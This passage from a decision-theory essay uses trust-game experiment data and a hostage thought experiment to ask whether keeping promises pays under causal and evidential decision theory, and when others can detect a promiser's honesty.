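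Neither of them offers a count, but the experiments give some idea. At everyday stakes, most people already have enough reason to keep their promises. The rest are hard to identify, so they lose little by being selfish. In Charness and Dufwenberg's game, compared with A staying out, a B player gains 5 dollars from being trusted if he will roll and 9 if he won't. If A trusts exactly those he judges honest, and is right with probability $q$, being honest earns more only when $5q > 9(1-q)$, which requires an accuracy of more than 64%. Players in the prediction experiments were right about 60% of the time. The actual A players, who had only written messages to judge by, trusted 30 of the 38 people who kept their promises and 8 of the 10 who broke them, so a selfish follower of CDT would have done well in that game.

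The hitchhiker's problem is more likely to arise when a great deal depends on a single promise and the usual reasons for keeping it are weak. Suppose a captor would release his hostage if he believed that she wouldn't identify him. She promises not to, but once she is free, she would rather see him in prison. The law won't hold her to the promise, her friends won't blame her for breaking it, and she is unlikely to feel guilty. EDT and CDT both imply that she should go to the police. If the captor decides by reading her face, even a slight ability to tell that she would do so could lead him to kill her.
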